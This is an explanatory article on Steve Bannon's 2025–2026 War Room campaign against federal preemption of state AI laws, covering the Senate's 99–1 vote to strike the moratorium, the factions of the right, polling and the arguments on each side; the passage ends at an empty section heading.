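# Steve Bannon's War Room campaign against federal preemption of state AI laws

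## Background: the show, the people and the fight over state AI laws

Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's chief strategist in the first months of his first presidency, hosts *War Room*, a daily political talk show. In 2025 he used it to campaign against federal proposals to block the artificial intelligence laws that American states had begun to pass. The proposals came from his own side, Republicans in Congress and the Trump administration, and much of the technology industry wanted them. Congress rejected the idea twice, in that summer's budget bill and again in the annual defence bill. Trump then signed an executive order with similar aims on 11 December 2025. At the end of November 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026), the federal effort still rested mainly on that order, a White House framework and a proposed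 agency statement, and Congress had passed no statute.

The campaign set two parts of Trump's coalition against each other. The MAGA populists, for whom Bannon speaks, are nationalists hostile to large technology companies. The tech right consists of investors, founders and officials who want the government to regulate AI lightly. The two groups had already quarrelled in early 2025 over visas for foreign technology workers and Elon Musk's place in the government.

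### Federal preemption and the moratorium

Under the US Constitution, valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, a principle called preemption. Congress can preempt state law expressly in a statute. Judges can also infer preemption if nobody could obey both laws at once or if the state law obstructs what Congress set out to do. The Federal Trade Commission relied on this kind of inference in July 2026, when it proposed a policy statement under which a law like Colorado's AI Act would be preempted "to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, responded that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

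How much state law survives depends on whether Congress sets a floor or a ceiling. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so states may require employers to pay more, and many do. A ceiling is a national rule that no state may exceed. Nguyen, in *The unholy alliance that killed the AI moratorium*, uses the wage comparison to explain why the United States still has no general privacy statute. Consumer groups will accept a federal law only if it is as strict as California's, while companies that handle data want relief from the growing number of state rules. AI companies were keen to avoid a similar buildup of state rules.

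The FRONTIER Act, a bill now before Congress from Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan, involves the same choice. It would stop states from placing new obligations on AI developers for risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. States would keep their general laws, protections for children and rules for the businesses and people who use AI. In November 2026 Trahan called instead for a federal floor, which would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place.

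In the summer of 2025, Bannon fought a proposed moratorium that would have barred states from making or enforcing AI laws for a fixed number of years, whether or not Congress passed any of its own. *The war is on for Congress' AI law ban* (Field, 2025) quotes the House text, under which no state could for ten years enforce "any law or regulation regulating artificial intelligence models, artificial intelligence systems". The ban also covered automated decision systems, a category broad enough to include programs that score loan applicants. Supporters expected Congress to use the time to draft a national standard, but the moratorium didn't require it to. If Congress had done nothing, there would have been neither state nor federal AI rules until the mid-2030s.

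Obsolete's *Inside Tech's Risky Gamble to Kill State AI Regulations for a Decade* describes this as "preemption with no replacement" and as unprecedented. That is nearly right, but in 1998 Congress suspended new state taxes on internet access without creating a federal tax in their place, a much smaller step than pausing regulation of a whole technology. Bannon and his ally Mike Davis call preemption without federal rules "AI amnesty". Supporters use the word "patchwork" for the fifty different sets of state rules that a company would otherwise have to follow at once.

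In *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI*, Sanders and Schneier (2025) credit Senator Ted Cruz with bringing the idea of a federal moratorium on state AI regulation into the budget debate, but Nguyen traces it to a proposal made a year earlier, in 2024, by the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank. Cruz raised the idea at a Senate hearing, and a House committee then wrote it into the budget bill.

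The Senate turned the ban into a condition on federal funding because the budget bill was moving through reconciliation, a procedure that needs only a simple majority but limits a bill to matters of taxing and spending. States that kept regulating AI would have lost access to a $500 million fund, possibly carved out of the federal rural broadband programme, Broadband Equity, Access and Deployment (BEAD). Legally, such a condition preempts nothing, because the state laws stay valid. The December order also works indirectly, because a president cannot repeal a state law by executive order. Alan Butler, EPIC's president, made that point within days of the signing, and the administration's use of lawsuits and funding conditions suggests that its lawyers knew it too.

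### Why the states were writing AI law

By 2025 there was little federal AI law that could preempt state laws. Trump had rescinded his predecessor's regulatory framework as one of his first acts in office, and Congress had passed only narrow legislation, chiefly the TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which deals with intimate images published without consent, including AI fakes. State legislatures acted instead. The Dispatch reported that lawmakers in all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and passed dozens of them.

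Republican states were among the early movers. Tennessee, where the music business is a large employer, passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect singers and everyone else against AI imitations of their voices. Texas legislators had just finished work on a law to protect children when they heard about the moratorium. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator there, told Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that the moratorium would undo it, and that two years would pass before the legislature could respond. (Texas holds a regular session only every other year.)

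Colorado, which Democrats govern, passed the most far-reaching law, but it never took effect in its original form. The 2024 AI Act would have required companies that build or use AI for consequential decisions, such as hiring and lending, to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that relies mainly on notifying the people affected. EPIC complained that the rewrite removed "many important safety and testing requirements". In September 2025, between the first and second federal attempts at preemption, California passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish their safety plans and report serious incidents.

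The state laws at stake were varied, and Republicans had written many of them. Voting to suspend them was awkward for a Republican senator whose own state had passed one, and it gave a populist broadcaster an issue to campaign on.

### War Room as a political instrument

Bannon started *War Room* in October 2019, as the House moved towards Trump's first impeachment. He broadcasts from the lower floor of his townhouse near the Capitol, four hours each weekday and two on Saturday. The right-wing channel Real America's Voice and the streaming site Rumble carry the video. Spotify and YouTube removed the show in the winter of 2020–21.

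Guests spend much of each programme explaining procedure, such as who controls a committee, when a vote will come and which senator is wavering. Unlike ordinary commentators, Bannon or a guest then tells listeners whom to phone. Nguyen describes a show built to make its audience press Republicans while a vote is still open. The practice has continued since the AI fight. On 26 June 2026 the lawyer Cleta Mitchell asked listeners on the programme to phone the White House and urge a veto of a housing bill (Media Matters, *Bannon guest Cleta Mitchell*, 2026). Politicians also come on the show to seek support and make commitments. When the moratorium reached the Senate, Josh Hawley of Missouri vowed on the show to get it out of the bill, the Texas Tribune (2025) reported.

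Bannon told Rice, in *Steve Bannon’s Second Term*, that the show speaks to "the cadre, the activist grassroots base", the volunteers who do the dull work of campaigns. After 2020 he urged them to take over the lowest offices in their county parties. Contorno and Treene, in *Steve Bannon is playing MAGA enforcer from the outside*, found county parties that had seen a jump in candidates for those posts. A Republican chairwoman in Texas attributed the jump to him. Early in 2025 he mobilized the same audience against Republican senators who were hesitating over Trump's cabinet nominees.

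Estimates of that audience's size are rough. According to Rice, the analytics firm Podtrac ranked the show back among Apple's top 20 news podcasts in mid-November 2024. In February 2025, Contorno and Treene wrote that it was at times among Apple's 100 most-downloaded podcasts of any kind, that tens of thousands more people watched live or in clips, and that over a million followed Bannon across various channels. Most of those followers seem to be on Rumble, where the ADL counted one million early in 2025, compared with fewer than 200,000 each on Instagram and X. UnHerd reports "hundreds of thousands" of listeners without giving a source. The largest figure, 8 million, comes from a 2022 newspaper report excerpted on Election Law Blog and refers to the satellite television homes that could receive the channel, not the number that watched it.

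None of these figures is audited, and followers on different platforms overlap. Most of the figures are consistent with a regular audience between the tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands. That is small for national television but large for a telephone campaign, since a few thousand determined callers can tie up a Senate office for a day. The Republican fundraiser Caroline Wren told Contorno and Treene that when she puts clients on Fox News "there's no feedback", whereas the response to a *War Room* appearance is immediate. Wren is a frequent guest and not a neutral source, but her remark fits the show's aim of getting its audience to act.

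Trump and a number of his allies watch War Room closely, according to *Bannon, Musk tiff will 'affect everybody'* (Pager and Haberman, 2025). However, a White House official told Contorno and Treene that Bannon "isn't impacting policy decisions," and Trump had sided with Musk in the quarrel over technology workers' visas. The programme's factual claims need checking because in 2023 researchers at the Brookings Institution ranked it first among political podcasts for false, misleading or unsubstantiated statements.

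### The main people

Bannon was an investment banker and head of the website Breitbart News before he ran Trump's 2016 campaign in its last months. Trump dismissed him from the White House in August 2017, and he has held no government post since. He is an economic nationalist who is deeply suspicious of AI. In May 2026 he joined more than 60 Trump allies in a letter asking the president to test and approve the most powerful AI models before release (Axios, *Scoop*, 2026). By September he and the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders were publicly agreeing that Washington was moving too slowly to rein in AI (Barrett, *Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon find rare common ground*, 2026).

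Mike Davis, a lawyer and former Senate aide, founded the Article III Project, a group that campaigns for conservative judges, and has a second organisation devoted to stricter oversight of large technology companies. He is also a lobbyist whose clients include big corporations. Davis does not represent Trump personally, although some reports have said he does, but he is close enough to text the administration. Joe Allen is *War Room*'s editor for AI. He came to the subject as a critic of transhumanism, the project of improving human beings by merging them with machines, and published a book against it in 2023.

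On the other side, David Sacks represented the tech right in the White House. An investor and former PayPal executive, he was Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency from January 2025 until March 2026, then stayed on as co-chair of the president's council of science advisers. Ted Cruz, Republican of Texas, was the moratorium's main proponent in the Senate. He chairs the Commerce Committee, which gives him a large say over which AI bills advance, as Gizmodo's *The Future of AI Is in Ted Cruz’s Hands Now* explains.

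Marsha Blackburn, Republican of Tennessee, opposed the moratorium, then agreed on a shorter version with Cruz, then led the amendment that removed it. She has long championed the Kids Online Safety Act, and Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* cites a report that she made the deal partly because she hoped Cruz would advance that bill.

Bannon was one of many opponents of preemption. UnHerd (2025) listed, alongside him, the Republican senators Hawley and Rand Paul and three governors from both parties: Gavin Newsom of California, Ron DeSantis of Florida and Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas. Trade unions and Democratic senators also opposed the moratorium. With so many opponents, it is hard to measure how much Bannon contributed to the result.

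### The three attempts

- **May to July 2025, the budget bill.** The House passed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act on 22 May with a ten-year moratorium in it. The Senate voted 99–1 on 1 July to strike the moratorium, and the bill became law without it.
- **November to December 2025, the defence bill.** Republican leaders and the White House tried to add preemption to the National Defense Authorization Act, which Congress passes every year. Congress passed the bill in December without it.
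- **11 December 2025, the December order.** Trump signed Executive Order 14365, directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

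## What Bannon argued, and what the supporters of preemption answered

Bannon has called AI "the most dangerous technology in the history of mankind", but he says he does not want to abolish it. AlterNet's *Trump's former chief strategist now warns* relays a November 2025 interview in which he told ABC News that he was speaking out against unregulated AI. A bill to stop states from regulating AI was an obvious target for him. But several of his arguments would support federal rules just as well as state ones, which later mattered to his allies.

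### A dangerous technology in few hands

On a *War Room* episode that Salon quoted in June 2025, Bannon predicted "the most fundamental radical transformation in all human history" and complained that "the most irresponsible people" were bringing it about. He named Musk, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and said the people building AI wanted money, power and eternal life. He went further than asking for regulation, concluding, "It must be stopped." His argument draws on the idea of the singularity, the point at which an AI can improve itself, each improvement speeds up the next, and people lose control of the process.

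Bannon believes the heads of AI companies when they describe how powerful AI will become, but distrusts them on nearly everything else. "I wouldn't trust these people to do anything," he said in November 2025, in a clip from Media Matters' *Steve Bannon mocks AI tech sector as “boy geniuses”* (2025). Part of his objection is religious. Joe Allen told Salon that Bannon has called transhumanism a blasphemy against the Holy Spirit, and means it more literally than Allen would. Rivalry may also be a motive, since Bannon was feuding with Musk and wanted Trump to nationalise his rocket company.

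Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, who first proposed the moratorium, agrees that someone should monitor the most capable models but wants the federal government to do it. In *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on “AI at a Crossroads”*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that state officials lack the necessary technical expertise and classified intelligence. He wanted Congress to give the job to the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation, with more money and authority. This is a sound answer to the fear of self-improving AI, because a model that escaped human control would not stay within one state. But the moratorium gave the center no new authority, and Thierer made his proposal for the center in September 2025, after the Senate had rejected the moratorium.

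Bannon also complained that a handful of rich men would answer to nobody. "You just can't let these tech bros not have any regulations for a decade," he told the Wall Street Journal during the Senate fight, as Transformer recounts. In November he said on the show that people who want "a license to do nails up here on Capitol Hill" face more regulation than AI companies do, according to NBC News' *From Steve Bannon to Elizabeth Warren, bipartisan backlash erupts*.

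The supporters of preemption replied that state laws would make the largest companies stronger. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen posted that same week. His firm, a16z, argues that a large platform may have hundreds or thousands of lawyers and can assign some to state compliance, while a startup cannot. In a post that The Daily BS (2025) reproduced, Cruz warned that without small AI companies the giants would "corner the market". The argument was well suited to populists because it turned their dislike of Big Tech into a reason for fewer state laws. Still, a legislature can exempt small firms, and California's 2025 law applies only to the largest developers. Andreessen also has money at stake because he invests in AI startups.

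Sanders and Schneier reject the complaint about compliance. They write that makers of cars, toys, food and drugs manage with differing local rules, and that AI companies already comply with stricter rules in the European Union. Their argument is convincing for OpenAI or Google but less so for a company of ten people.

Preemption's supporters relied most on competition with China. Cruz argued at two conferences in September 2025 that the country that wins the AI race will spread its values through the technology, and that a Chinese victory would make AI a tool of surveillance and control. According to the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*, he said that the American and European economies were about equal in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger, partly because Bill Clinton regulated the internet lightly while Europe did not. Cruz named shale oil and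 gas as the other cause, so the comparison does not show how much light regulation contributed, let alone what a few state AI laws would cost the economy.

The populists accept that China is a rival, but they would rather deny it American technology than free American companies from regulation. Hawley wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, and Bannon accuses the "Broligarchs" of persuading Washington that selling Beijing the whole AI "ecosystem" carries no risk.

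### States' rights and the reach of California

Republicans could object to preemption on states' rights grounds whatever they thought of AI. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, wrote that states must keep the right to legislate on "AI and anything else for the benefit of their state". Ron DeSantis said that preemption "takes away our sovereignty". Sarah Huckabee Sanders and 16 other Republican governors told congressional leaders that they shared Trump's goal of AI dominance but could not support a measure that stopped states from protecting their citizens. Bannon also objected to the procedure, saying that Republican leaders were trying to slip preemption into a 9,000-page must-pass defence bill "in the dark of night".

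Sacks based his answer on Congress's constitutional power to regulate commerce between the states. In a post that MRC Free Speech America (2025), a conservative group concerned with online censorship, reported, he called it "clearly interstate commerce" when a company develops a model in one state, trains it in a second, runs it in a third and delivers it over national networks. Baker and Depp (2025), in *A Federal AI Moratorium Is the America-First Policy the Constitution Requires*, used the democratic argument in favor of preemption, writing that people who cannot vote in California should not have to live under its AI laws. Thierer said that "Sacramento and Albany should not be dictating AI policy for the entire nation".

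A Lawfare comparison of AI with pork shows why AI may differ from other goods. When California set standards for the pork sold there, farmers could in theory raise some pigs to those standards and the rest as before. An AI developer cannot train only part of a model under California's rules. If California regulates training and the developer wants customers there, the whole country gets a model made to California's standard.

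This is a serious point about rules for building models, but it doesn't apply to rules for using them. A company can make a chatbot disclose that it is a machine to users in Utah and not in Nevada, just as an employer can follow one state's hiring law in that state only. Thierer makes much the same distinction between development and use, and would let states punish harmful uses under their general laws. Sacks did not always make this distinction when he argued for preemption, and warned of "50 different AI models for 50 different states", as the investment platform Webull reported. But if the largest state's training rules bind everyone, companies will build one model to the strictest standard rather than fifty models.

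The commerce argument also doesn't settle who ought to regulate. It shows that Congress may displace state AI laws, which few Republican opponents of preemption denied. Baker and Depp go further and contend that state AI laws already violate the Constitution. Thierer says more cautiously that courts may strike down a state law if its burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits. The Supreme Court let California's pork law stand in 2023.

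Supporters of preemption also cite the number of state AI bills, more than 1,000 in 2025. Companies have to obey only the dozens that became law. But the worry about a patchwork of state laws extends beyond Republicans and the industry. Thierer quoted three Democratic governors who shared it, including Colorado's Jared Polis, who had endorsed a moratorium.

### Children, creators and conservatives

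Mike Davis condensed the campaign's demands into "four Cs": children, creators, conservatives and communities. "Communities" mainly meant places burdened by data centres. Blackburn had already spoken of "kids, creators, and conservatives" during the summer fight.

Texas state senator Angela Paxton summed up the opponents' case on children by saying "we don't beta-test on our kids". Opponents could also point to state laws that the moratorium put at risk. The Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* cited Utah's ban on mental health chatbots pitching advertisements to users, requirements in several states that AI companions disclose that they are not human, and bans in many states on AI-made pornographic fakes.

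Cruz could reply that he had sponsored the TAKE IT DOWN Act and had a bill pending to keep children under 13 off social media. Neither measure would have replaced Utah's chatbot law. By December Sacks was giving a better answer, that states could still regulate for child safety under the administration's plan. That was a concession to the campaign, because the House's ten-year ban had no exception for children.

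The case that preemption would hurt creators is more mixed. Davis wants AI companies to get artists' consent before training models on their work. Sacks pointed out that copyright is a federal matter, so state laws would do little for an author whose books a company had used in training. State law matters more for voices and likenesses, which Tennessee's ELVIS Act protects. Davis also told *War Room* listeners that the moratorium would "destroy" news media, especially conservative outlets that depend on clicks and advertising.

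Both sides appealed to the fear of censorship. Florida and Texas have passed laws that make it harder for technology companies to suppress conservative views, and Davis said on the show that under the moratorium "these AI companies can just ignore those laws". The Tech Oversight Project (2025), which campaigned against the moratorium, published the remark. Davis probably overstated the danger. The moratorium had an exception for general laws, and a law that forbids platforms to remove posts for their viewpoint, whether a person or a program removes them, would have had a good case for qualifying.

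Sacks and Cruz thought the greater threat came from Democratic states. Sacks wrote that California, Colorado and Illinois were trying to penalise "algorithmic discrimination", and he blamed this kind of "ideological meddling" for the images of a black George Washington produced by Google's Gemini model. Cruz said Colorado's law turned AI into "the left's DEI police", according to the Daily Caller News Foundation. Sacks added that red states could do little to protect conservatives while California had the larger market and most of the industry.

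The Gemini example is weak because Sacks named no state law that had required Google to do any of this, and Colorado's law had not taken effect. His point about market power is harder to dismiss. But some conservatives feared that a future Democratic president would use whatever federal rules Congress wrote against the right, whereas leaving state laws in place would at least let Texas keep its own.

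### Jobs

In late May 2025 Amodei predicted that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs. Axios' *MAGA's AI juggling act* (2025) reported that Bannon took up the warning at once, telling his audience to expect "mass unemployment, particularly among entry-level people under 30". He worries about that age group because he considers a person's twenties "the most important decade for getting into a profession". By January 2026 he was saying that AI already blocked entry to administrative, managerial and junior technical work. He also blamed AI for Trump's falling approval among the youngest voters, though the decline could have many other causes.

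Defenders of preemption seldom answered the jobs argument directly. The White House talked mainly about beating China, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). They could have replied that the state laws in dispute dealt with discrimination, children, imitated voices and safety plans, and that none would stop a company from replacing junior staff with software. The argument gave Bannon's listeners a reason to care about AI, but little reason to prefer state law. Politico's figures also suggest that his own followers were less receptive to it than Trump's other voters. Among Trump voters who identify with MAGA, 42 percent expected AI to eliminate more jobs than it creates, compared with 51 percent of Trump's other voters.

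### Is "AI amnesty" a fair name?

An amnesty normally forgives offences already committed. Baker and Depp call the slogan "untethered from legal realities", because states could have gone on enforcing their laws against fraud, discrimination and sexual abuse whatever technology the offender used. In *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, Frazier and Thierer (2025) reach a similar conclusion from the House text. A state could still have applied a requirement to AI if it applied in the same way to other systems that do a comparable job. This would have allowed a consumer protection law against deceptive practices, but not a duty that fell only on AI companies. Federal law would also have stayed in force.

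So the moratorium would not have let an AI company off an ordinary fraud or negligence claim. It is far less certain which other state laws would have survived. In *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, Bullock (2025) found very little agreement among experts on what “generally applicable” means. California's safety law would probably have lost its force, because it singles out AI companies. The ELVIS Act is harder to classify, because it bans unauthorised copies of a voice by any technological means, but Tennessee plainly passed it because of AI. Bullock expected different courts to reach different answers.

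Frazier and Thierer suggest that a state worried about biased lending could strengthen its discrimination law for all automated decision systems instead of singling out AI. But the moratorium also covered those systems, so a lender could have challenged that law too.

The exceptions also changed as the bill moved through Congress. ARI (2025), a group that favours AI safeguards, noted that the House version exempted state laws carrying criminal penalties and the Senate committee's version did not. The later compromise between Cruz and Blackburn protected certain kinds of law only if they put no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. The legal research group LawAI expected that wording to lead to extensive litigation, including over laws on child sexual abuse material.

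General laws are also limited because they mostly work after somebody has been hurt, as The Daily Signal's *Tech Neutrality Lets Big Tech Off the Hook* argues from the right. A family can sue over a chatbot that encouraged a teenager's suicide, but a rule requiring safeguards might have prevented the death. The moratorium would have suspended such state rules.

The word "amnesty" is therefore misleading about the companies' legal liability, but it is a reasonable, if heated, description of their release from rules written for AI. It fits the budget bill best. By December 2025, Sacks was promising a federal framework and denying that he wanted a moratorium, although Congress had no such framework to consider.

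### Davis wanted safeguards, Allen wanted delay

The promise of a framework exposed a difference inside the campaign, because Davis had never objected to federal preemption as such. South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs* reported his comments on *War Room*, where he said that the technology companies had first sought "total amnesty" but now accepted that they must deal with his four Cs. He was negotiating with Sacks and the rest of Trump's AI team, and he conceded that companies had a point about inconsistent state laws. But he said "there is no path to federal preemption" if the four Cs went unaddressed.

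Sacks adopted Davis's formula but replaced "conservatives" with "censorship" and added a fifth C for competitiveness. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* (2026) describes the resulting consensus as no preemption without a national framework. That left open what the framework would contain, and Davis backed a demanding version. In March 2026 his Article III Project endorsed Blackburn's draft TRUMP AMERICA AI Act, which would create a single federal rulebook, require companies to obtain creators' consent and order regular audits for bias against conservatives. Thierer had asked Congress to stop states from imposing bias audits because he thought them cumbersome. On that question Davis was closer to Colorado's Democrats than to the free-market right, although he and the Democrats were concerned about bias against different groups.

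Allen, by contrast, told Mitchell (2026), in *Inside ‘the Most Brutal Fight in Washington’*, that people should use the states "as much as possible to impede these companies' advancement", as well as to protect the vulnerable and give them means of redress. Unlike Bannon, he thought at that point that AI could not yet take Americans' jobs, and he wanted states to "throw sand in the gears" before it could. To Allen, the cost and delay that Andreessen blames on fifty state rulebooks are part of their value. A good federal law would give Davis what he asked for but could leave Allen worse off, because it would remove the fifty places where opponents can slow a company down.

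Bannon stands somewhere between them. In 2026 he demanded federal action, but his proposal that the government vet powerful models before release would slow the companies more than most state laws would.

### The factions of the right

Mitchell, writing in the conservative Daily Signal in January 2026, divided the right into four groups. The accelerationists are largely the tech right. Bannon conceded that they were by far the strongest on paper because of their positions in the White House. Andreessen's firm had also backed a $100 million political fund to oppose strict AI safeguards. The populists, with Bannon as a leader, care most about jobs and manufacturing. A pro-family group puts children and human dignity first, and one of its members, Michael Toscano of the Institute for Family Studies, wants religious Americans to have a formal voice in AI policy. The national security group, in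 which Hawley is prominent, worries about Chinese access to American technology and has clashed with the administration over sales of Nvidia's chips.

Tim Estes, who runs a company that makes the internet safer for children, told Mitchell that the last three groups had allied against the first and made up more than 80 percent of Trump's base. He cited no survey, and his business gives him an interest in stricter rules. The groups also overlap, since Hawley belongs in at least two. Governors who simply resent federal interference fit none of them well. In 2025 the allies shared a hostility to the large technology companies. Thierer called that animus "the differentiating factor" in the moratorium's defeat in the R Street Institute's *How a GOP rift doomed a ban on state AI laws*.

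### What Republican voters told pollsters

Most of the polling on preemption comes from its opponents. In June 2025 the Institute for Family Studies, where Toscano works, commissioned YouGov to ask 763 people who had voted in 2024 about "Congressional legislation that would block states from regulating A.I. for ten years". Of all respondents, 55 percent opposed it and 18 percent supported it, and among Trump voters opponents led by more than 20 points. In November the institute surveyed about 1,000 people on putting a ban on state AI regulation into "a military spending bill". The Institute for Family Studies' *Poll* found 43 percent of Trump voters against, 25 percent in favour and 32 percent unsure. The institute did not mention in either question that federal rules might replace the state ones.

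A survey by another opponent of preemption shows why that omission matters. Demand Progress' *National AI Toplines* (2025) reports on an online sample of 2,257 likely voters in late November 2025. When asked about a bill to prevent states from passing AI laws, Republicans sided with the states by 47 percent to 41, a lead that sampling error could explain. But they preferred a single national standard to a federal minimum that states could exceed, by 46 percent to 38. They leaned further toward preemption when a question gave each party's argument over the defence bill and named the parties. Only 32 percent then agreed that the provision did not belong in the bill, while 44 percent chose the Republican argument about innovation and growth.

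Most Republicans still wanted AI regulated. In the same survey, 82 percent of them wanted developers to meet national safety standards before releasing new models. In Politico's May 2026 poll, only 13 percent of Trump voters wanted the federal government to stay out and let the market decide. Fifty-nine percent of Trump voters said the federal government should set the rules, and 24 percent said the states should. Those answers are closer to Davis's position than to Allen's and suggest that the states' rights argument persuaded Republican officeholders more than their voters.

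## How the campaign put pressure on Congress

### From a ten-year ban to a five-year condition

The House passed the budget bill on 22 May 2025 by 215 votes to 214. The same day, Sullivan (2025) pointed out in *A Federal AI Power Move... without a Real Preemption Clause* that the ten-year moratorium was in a part of the bill about modernising federal computer systems.

Marjorie Taylor Greene admitted on 3 June that she had voted for the bill without knowing about the clause. She promised to vote no if it came back from the Senate, a serious threat to a bill that had passed by one vote. According to Nguyen, pro-Trump media took up the issue after her admission. Forty state attorneys general had already called the measure "irresponsible", as StateScoop's *Attorneys general urge Congress to reject ‘irresponsible’ state AI law moratorium* reported.

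In the Senate, Ted Cruz tied the ban to broadband money to satisfy the Byrd Rule, which limits what reconciliation bills can contain. He first proposed shutting states that regulated AI out of the whole $42 billion BEAD programme, Insurance Journal (2025) reported, and in late June narrowed the penalty to a new $500 million fund. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on his committee, denied that he had narrowed it. Broadband Breakfast's *Cruz Revises AI Moratorium, Claims it Doesn’t Target BEAD Funding* (2025) called the dispute "a $40 billion disagreement".

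Each of them had a point, judging by the last version of the text (Congressional Record, 2025). A state had to suspend its AI laws only if it accepted money from the new fund. But if it took the money and then broke that condition, federal officials could "deobligate grant funds awarded to" it, and the clause did not limit this to grants from the new fund. A state could therefore have put a broadband grant worth hundreds of millions of dollars at risk by accepting a much smaller one for AI.

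Under the same wording, a state could also have refused the new money and kept its laws. Split equally among fifty states, the $500 million comes to $10 million each, which California could easily have done without. The Senate's moratorium was therefore much weaker than the House's, although both sides kept calling it a ban. Linking it to broadband also created new opponents. Axios' *How advocates killed the AI moratorium* (2025) says the link "backfired" because opponents could now warn rural states about their internet connections. According to the law firm Mintz (2025), even the AI companies disagreed about whether preemption was worth the risk to broadband funds.

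On Sunday 29 June, Cruz and Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise. It cut the moratorium from ten years to five and listed the kinds of state law that would survive, including laws on child online safety and on a person's voice or likeness. These laws still had to meet the "undue or disproportionate burden" test.

At 9:55 that evening LawAI published *The AI Moratorium*, in which two of its lawyers, Arnold and Bullock (2025), argued that the deal would probably fail to protect the laws Blackburn wanted to save. Tennessee's ELVIS Act falls almost entirely on AI companies, so its burden on AI is disproportionate by design. Arnold and Bullock also argued that the comma between the burden test and the list suggested that the test governed every item, not only the last one, the common law.

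The R Street Institute's *The Blackburn-Cruz AI Regulatory Pause Compromise Offers a Path Forward* accused critics of trying to "scare people" about loopholes. It predicted the opposite problem, that states would disguise AI rules as general laws to qualify for the exemption. That may be right about future laws, but it does not answer the point about the ELVIS Act.

### Monday 30 June

Striking the clause took 51 votes, because a tie defeats an amendment. If all 47 members on the Democratic side voted to strike it, four of the 53 Republicans had to join them. The Texas Tribune had named four firm Republican opponents on 27 June: Blackburn, Josh Hawley, Rand Paul and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin. Blackburn's deal left the opponents one vote short. Nguyen counted only Hawley and Paul as likely rebels that Monday, and by that count they were two short.

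Nguyen reconstructed the day from interviews with Bannon, Davis and people on the losing side. At about 8 am Davis phoned Bannon and asked to take over the first hour of *War Room*. Bannon hesitated because he wanted his audience to press senators about many other parts of the budget bill, and he had assumed that a deal that satisfied Blackburn would satisfy his listeners. Davis told him the compromise was "actually worse than the original". LawAI had published much the same criticism ten hours earlier, though Davis may have reached it independently.

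Davis went on the air and urged viewers to call their senators and tell them to reject an "AI amnesty" for "trillion-dollar Big Tech monopolists", according to AP's *How a rift over regulation doomed the big bill's ban*. Afterward, Bannon spoke to Blackburn by phone. He said he told her that his audience loved her and would make as many calls as she needed, and added, "don't think you have to compromise".

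Meanwhile, Cantwell and Ed Markey, a Democrat from Massachusetts, filed an amendment to remove the clause. The Senate Commerce Committee's *What Others Are Saying About the Blackburn-Cruz AI Moratorium Amendment*, a collection that publicises Cantwell's side, includes statements from a coalition of more than 130 organisations, a dockworkers' union, a church ministry and Common Sense Media, a children's media group. Several made LawAI's point about the burden test.

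By 2 pm a Republican-connected lobbyist had texted Nguyen that Blackburn would apparently move to strip the clause. At about 6 pm Bannon announced on *War Room* that she had abandoned the deal. A Republican aide denied this to reporters, but Blackburn confirmed it at 8 pm, calling the provision "not acceptable". An hour later she filed her own amendment with Cantwell. Susan Collins of Maine, a moderate Republican, then signed on, becoming the fourth Republican vote by Nguyen's count. At about 10 pm Cruz told a reporter that the night was young.

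By then, only Trump could plausibly have saved the clause. Cruz later told the Senate that Trump had called the compromise "terrific" in a conversation the night before. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and David Sacks had publicly endorsed the moratorium. Davis told AP that he texted Trump and advised him to stay neutral. There was a rumour that Trump would speak up at 1 am, but he never did. Davis's advice may not have been the reason, since Trump wanted the whole bill by 4 July and had little reason to start a quarrel over one clause.

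Cruz began speaking at 4:04 am on Tuesday 1 July, voting started at 4:09, and by 4:24 the Senate had struck the moratorium by 99 votes to 1 (Senate Daily Press Gallery, 2025). Thom Tillis of North Carolina, who had just announced his retirement, cast the only vote against removing it.

### What 9,000 contacts amount to

Davis told Nguyen that "3,000 people made 9,000 contacts with their home state senators" and that they had kept the Senate switchboards busy "all day and all night". Nobody has audited the figure. If it is accurate, 9,000 contacts average 90 for each of the 100 Senate offices, or about 170 for each Republican office if the callers contacted only Republicans.

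The contacts would have been spread unevenly, because people were contacting their own states' senators. Texas has about nine percent of the country's population, so Cruz and his colleague John Cornyn might have had 400 contacts each. Tennessee has about two percent, which would give Blackburn around 90, or nine an hour over a ten-hour day. A receptionist would notice that, but it would hardly overwhelm an office, particularly on a day when the rest of the budget bill was also drawing calls.

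The 3,000 people Davis counted were probably only one to ten percent of *War Room*'s regular audience. However, he may have counted only the contacts he could track, which would exclude listeners who simply called the switchboard.

The calls could still have had more influence than their number suggests. They came from committed Republicans, who tend to vote in primaries, and concerned a clause that most voters had never heard of. A senator who hears from 90 such people in a day, and from nobody on the other side, may reasonably conclude that nobody at home supports the clause. But the figures don't show that callers overwhelmed the Senate. If Bannon's intervention was decisive, it was more likely because of his conversation with Blackburn than the volume of calls.

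### Who changed Blackburn's mind?

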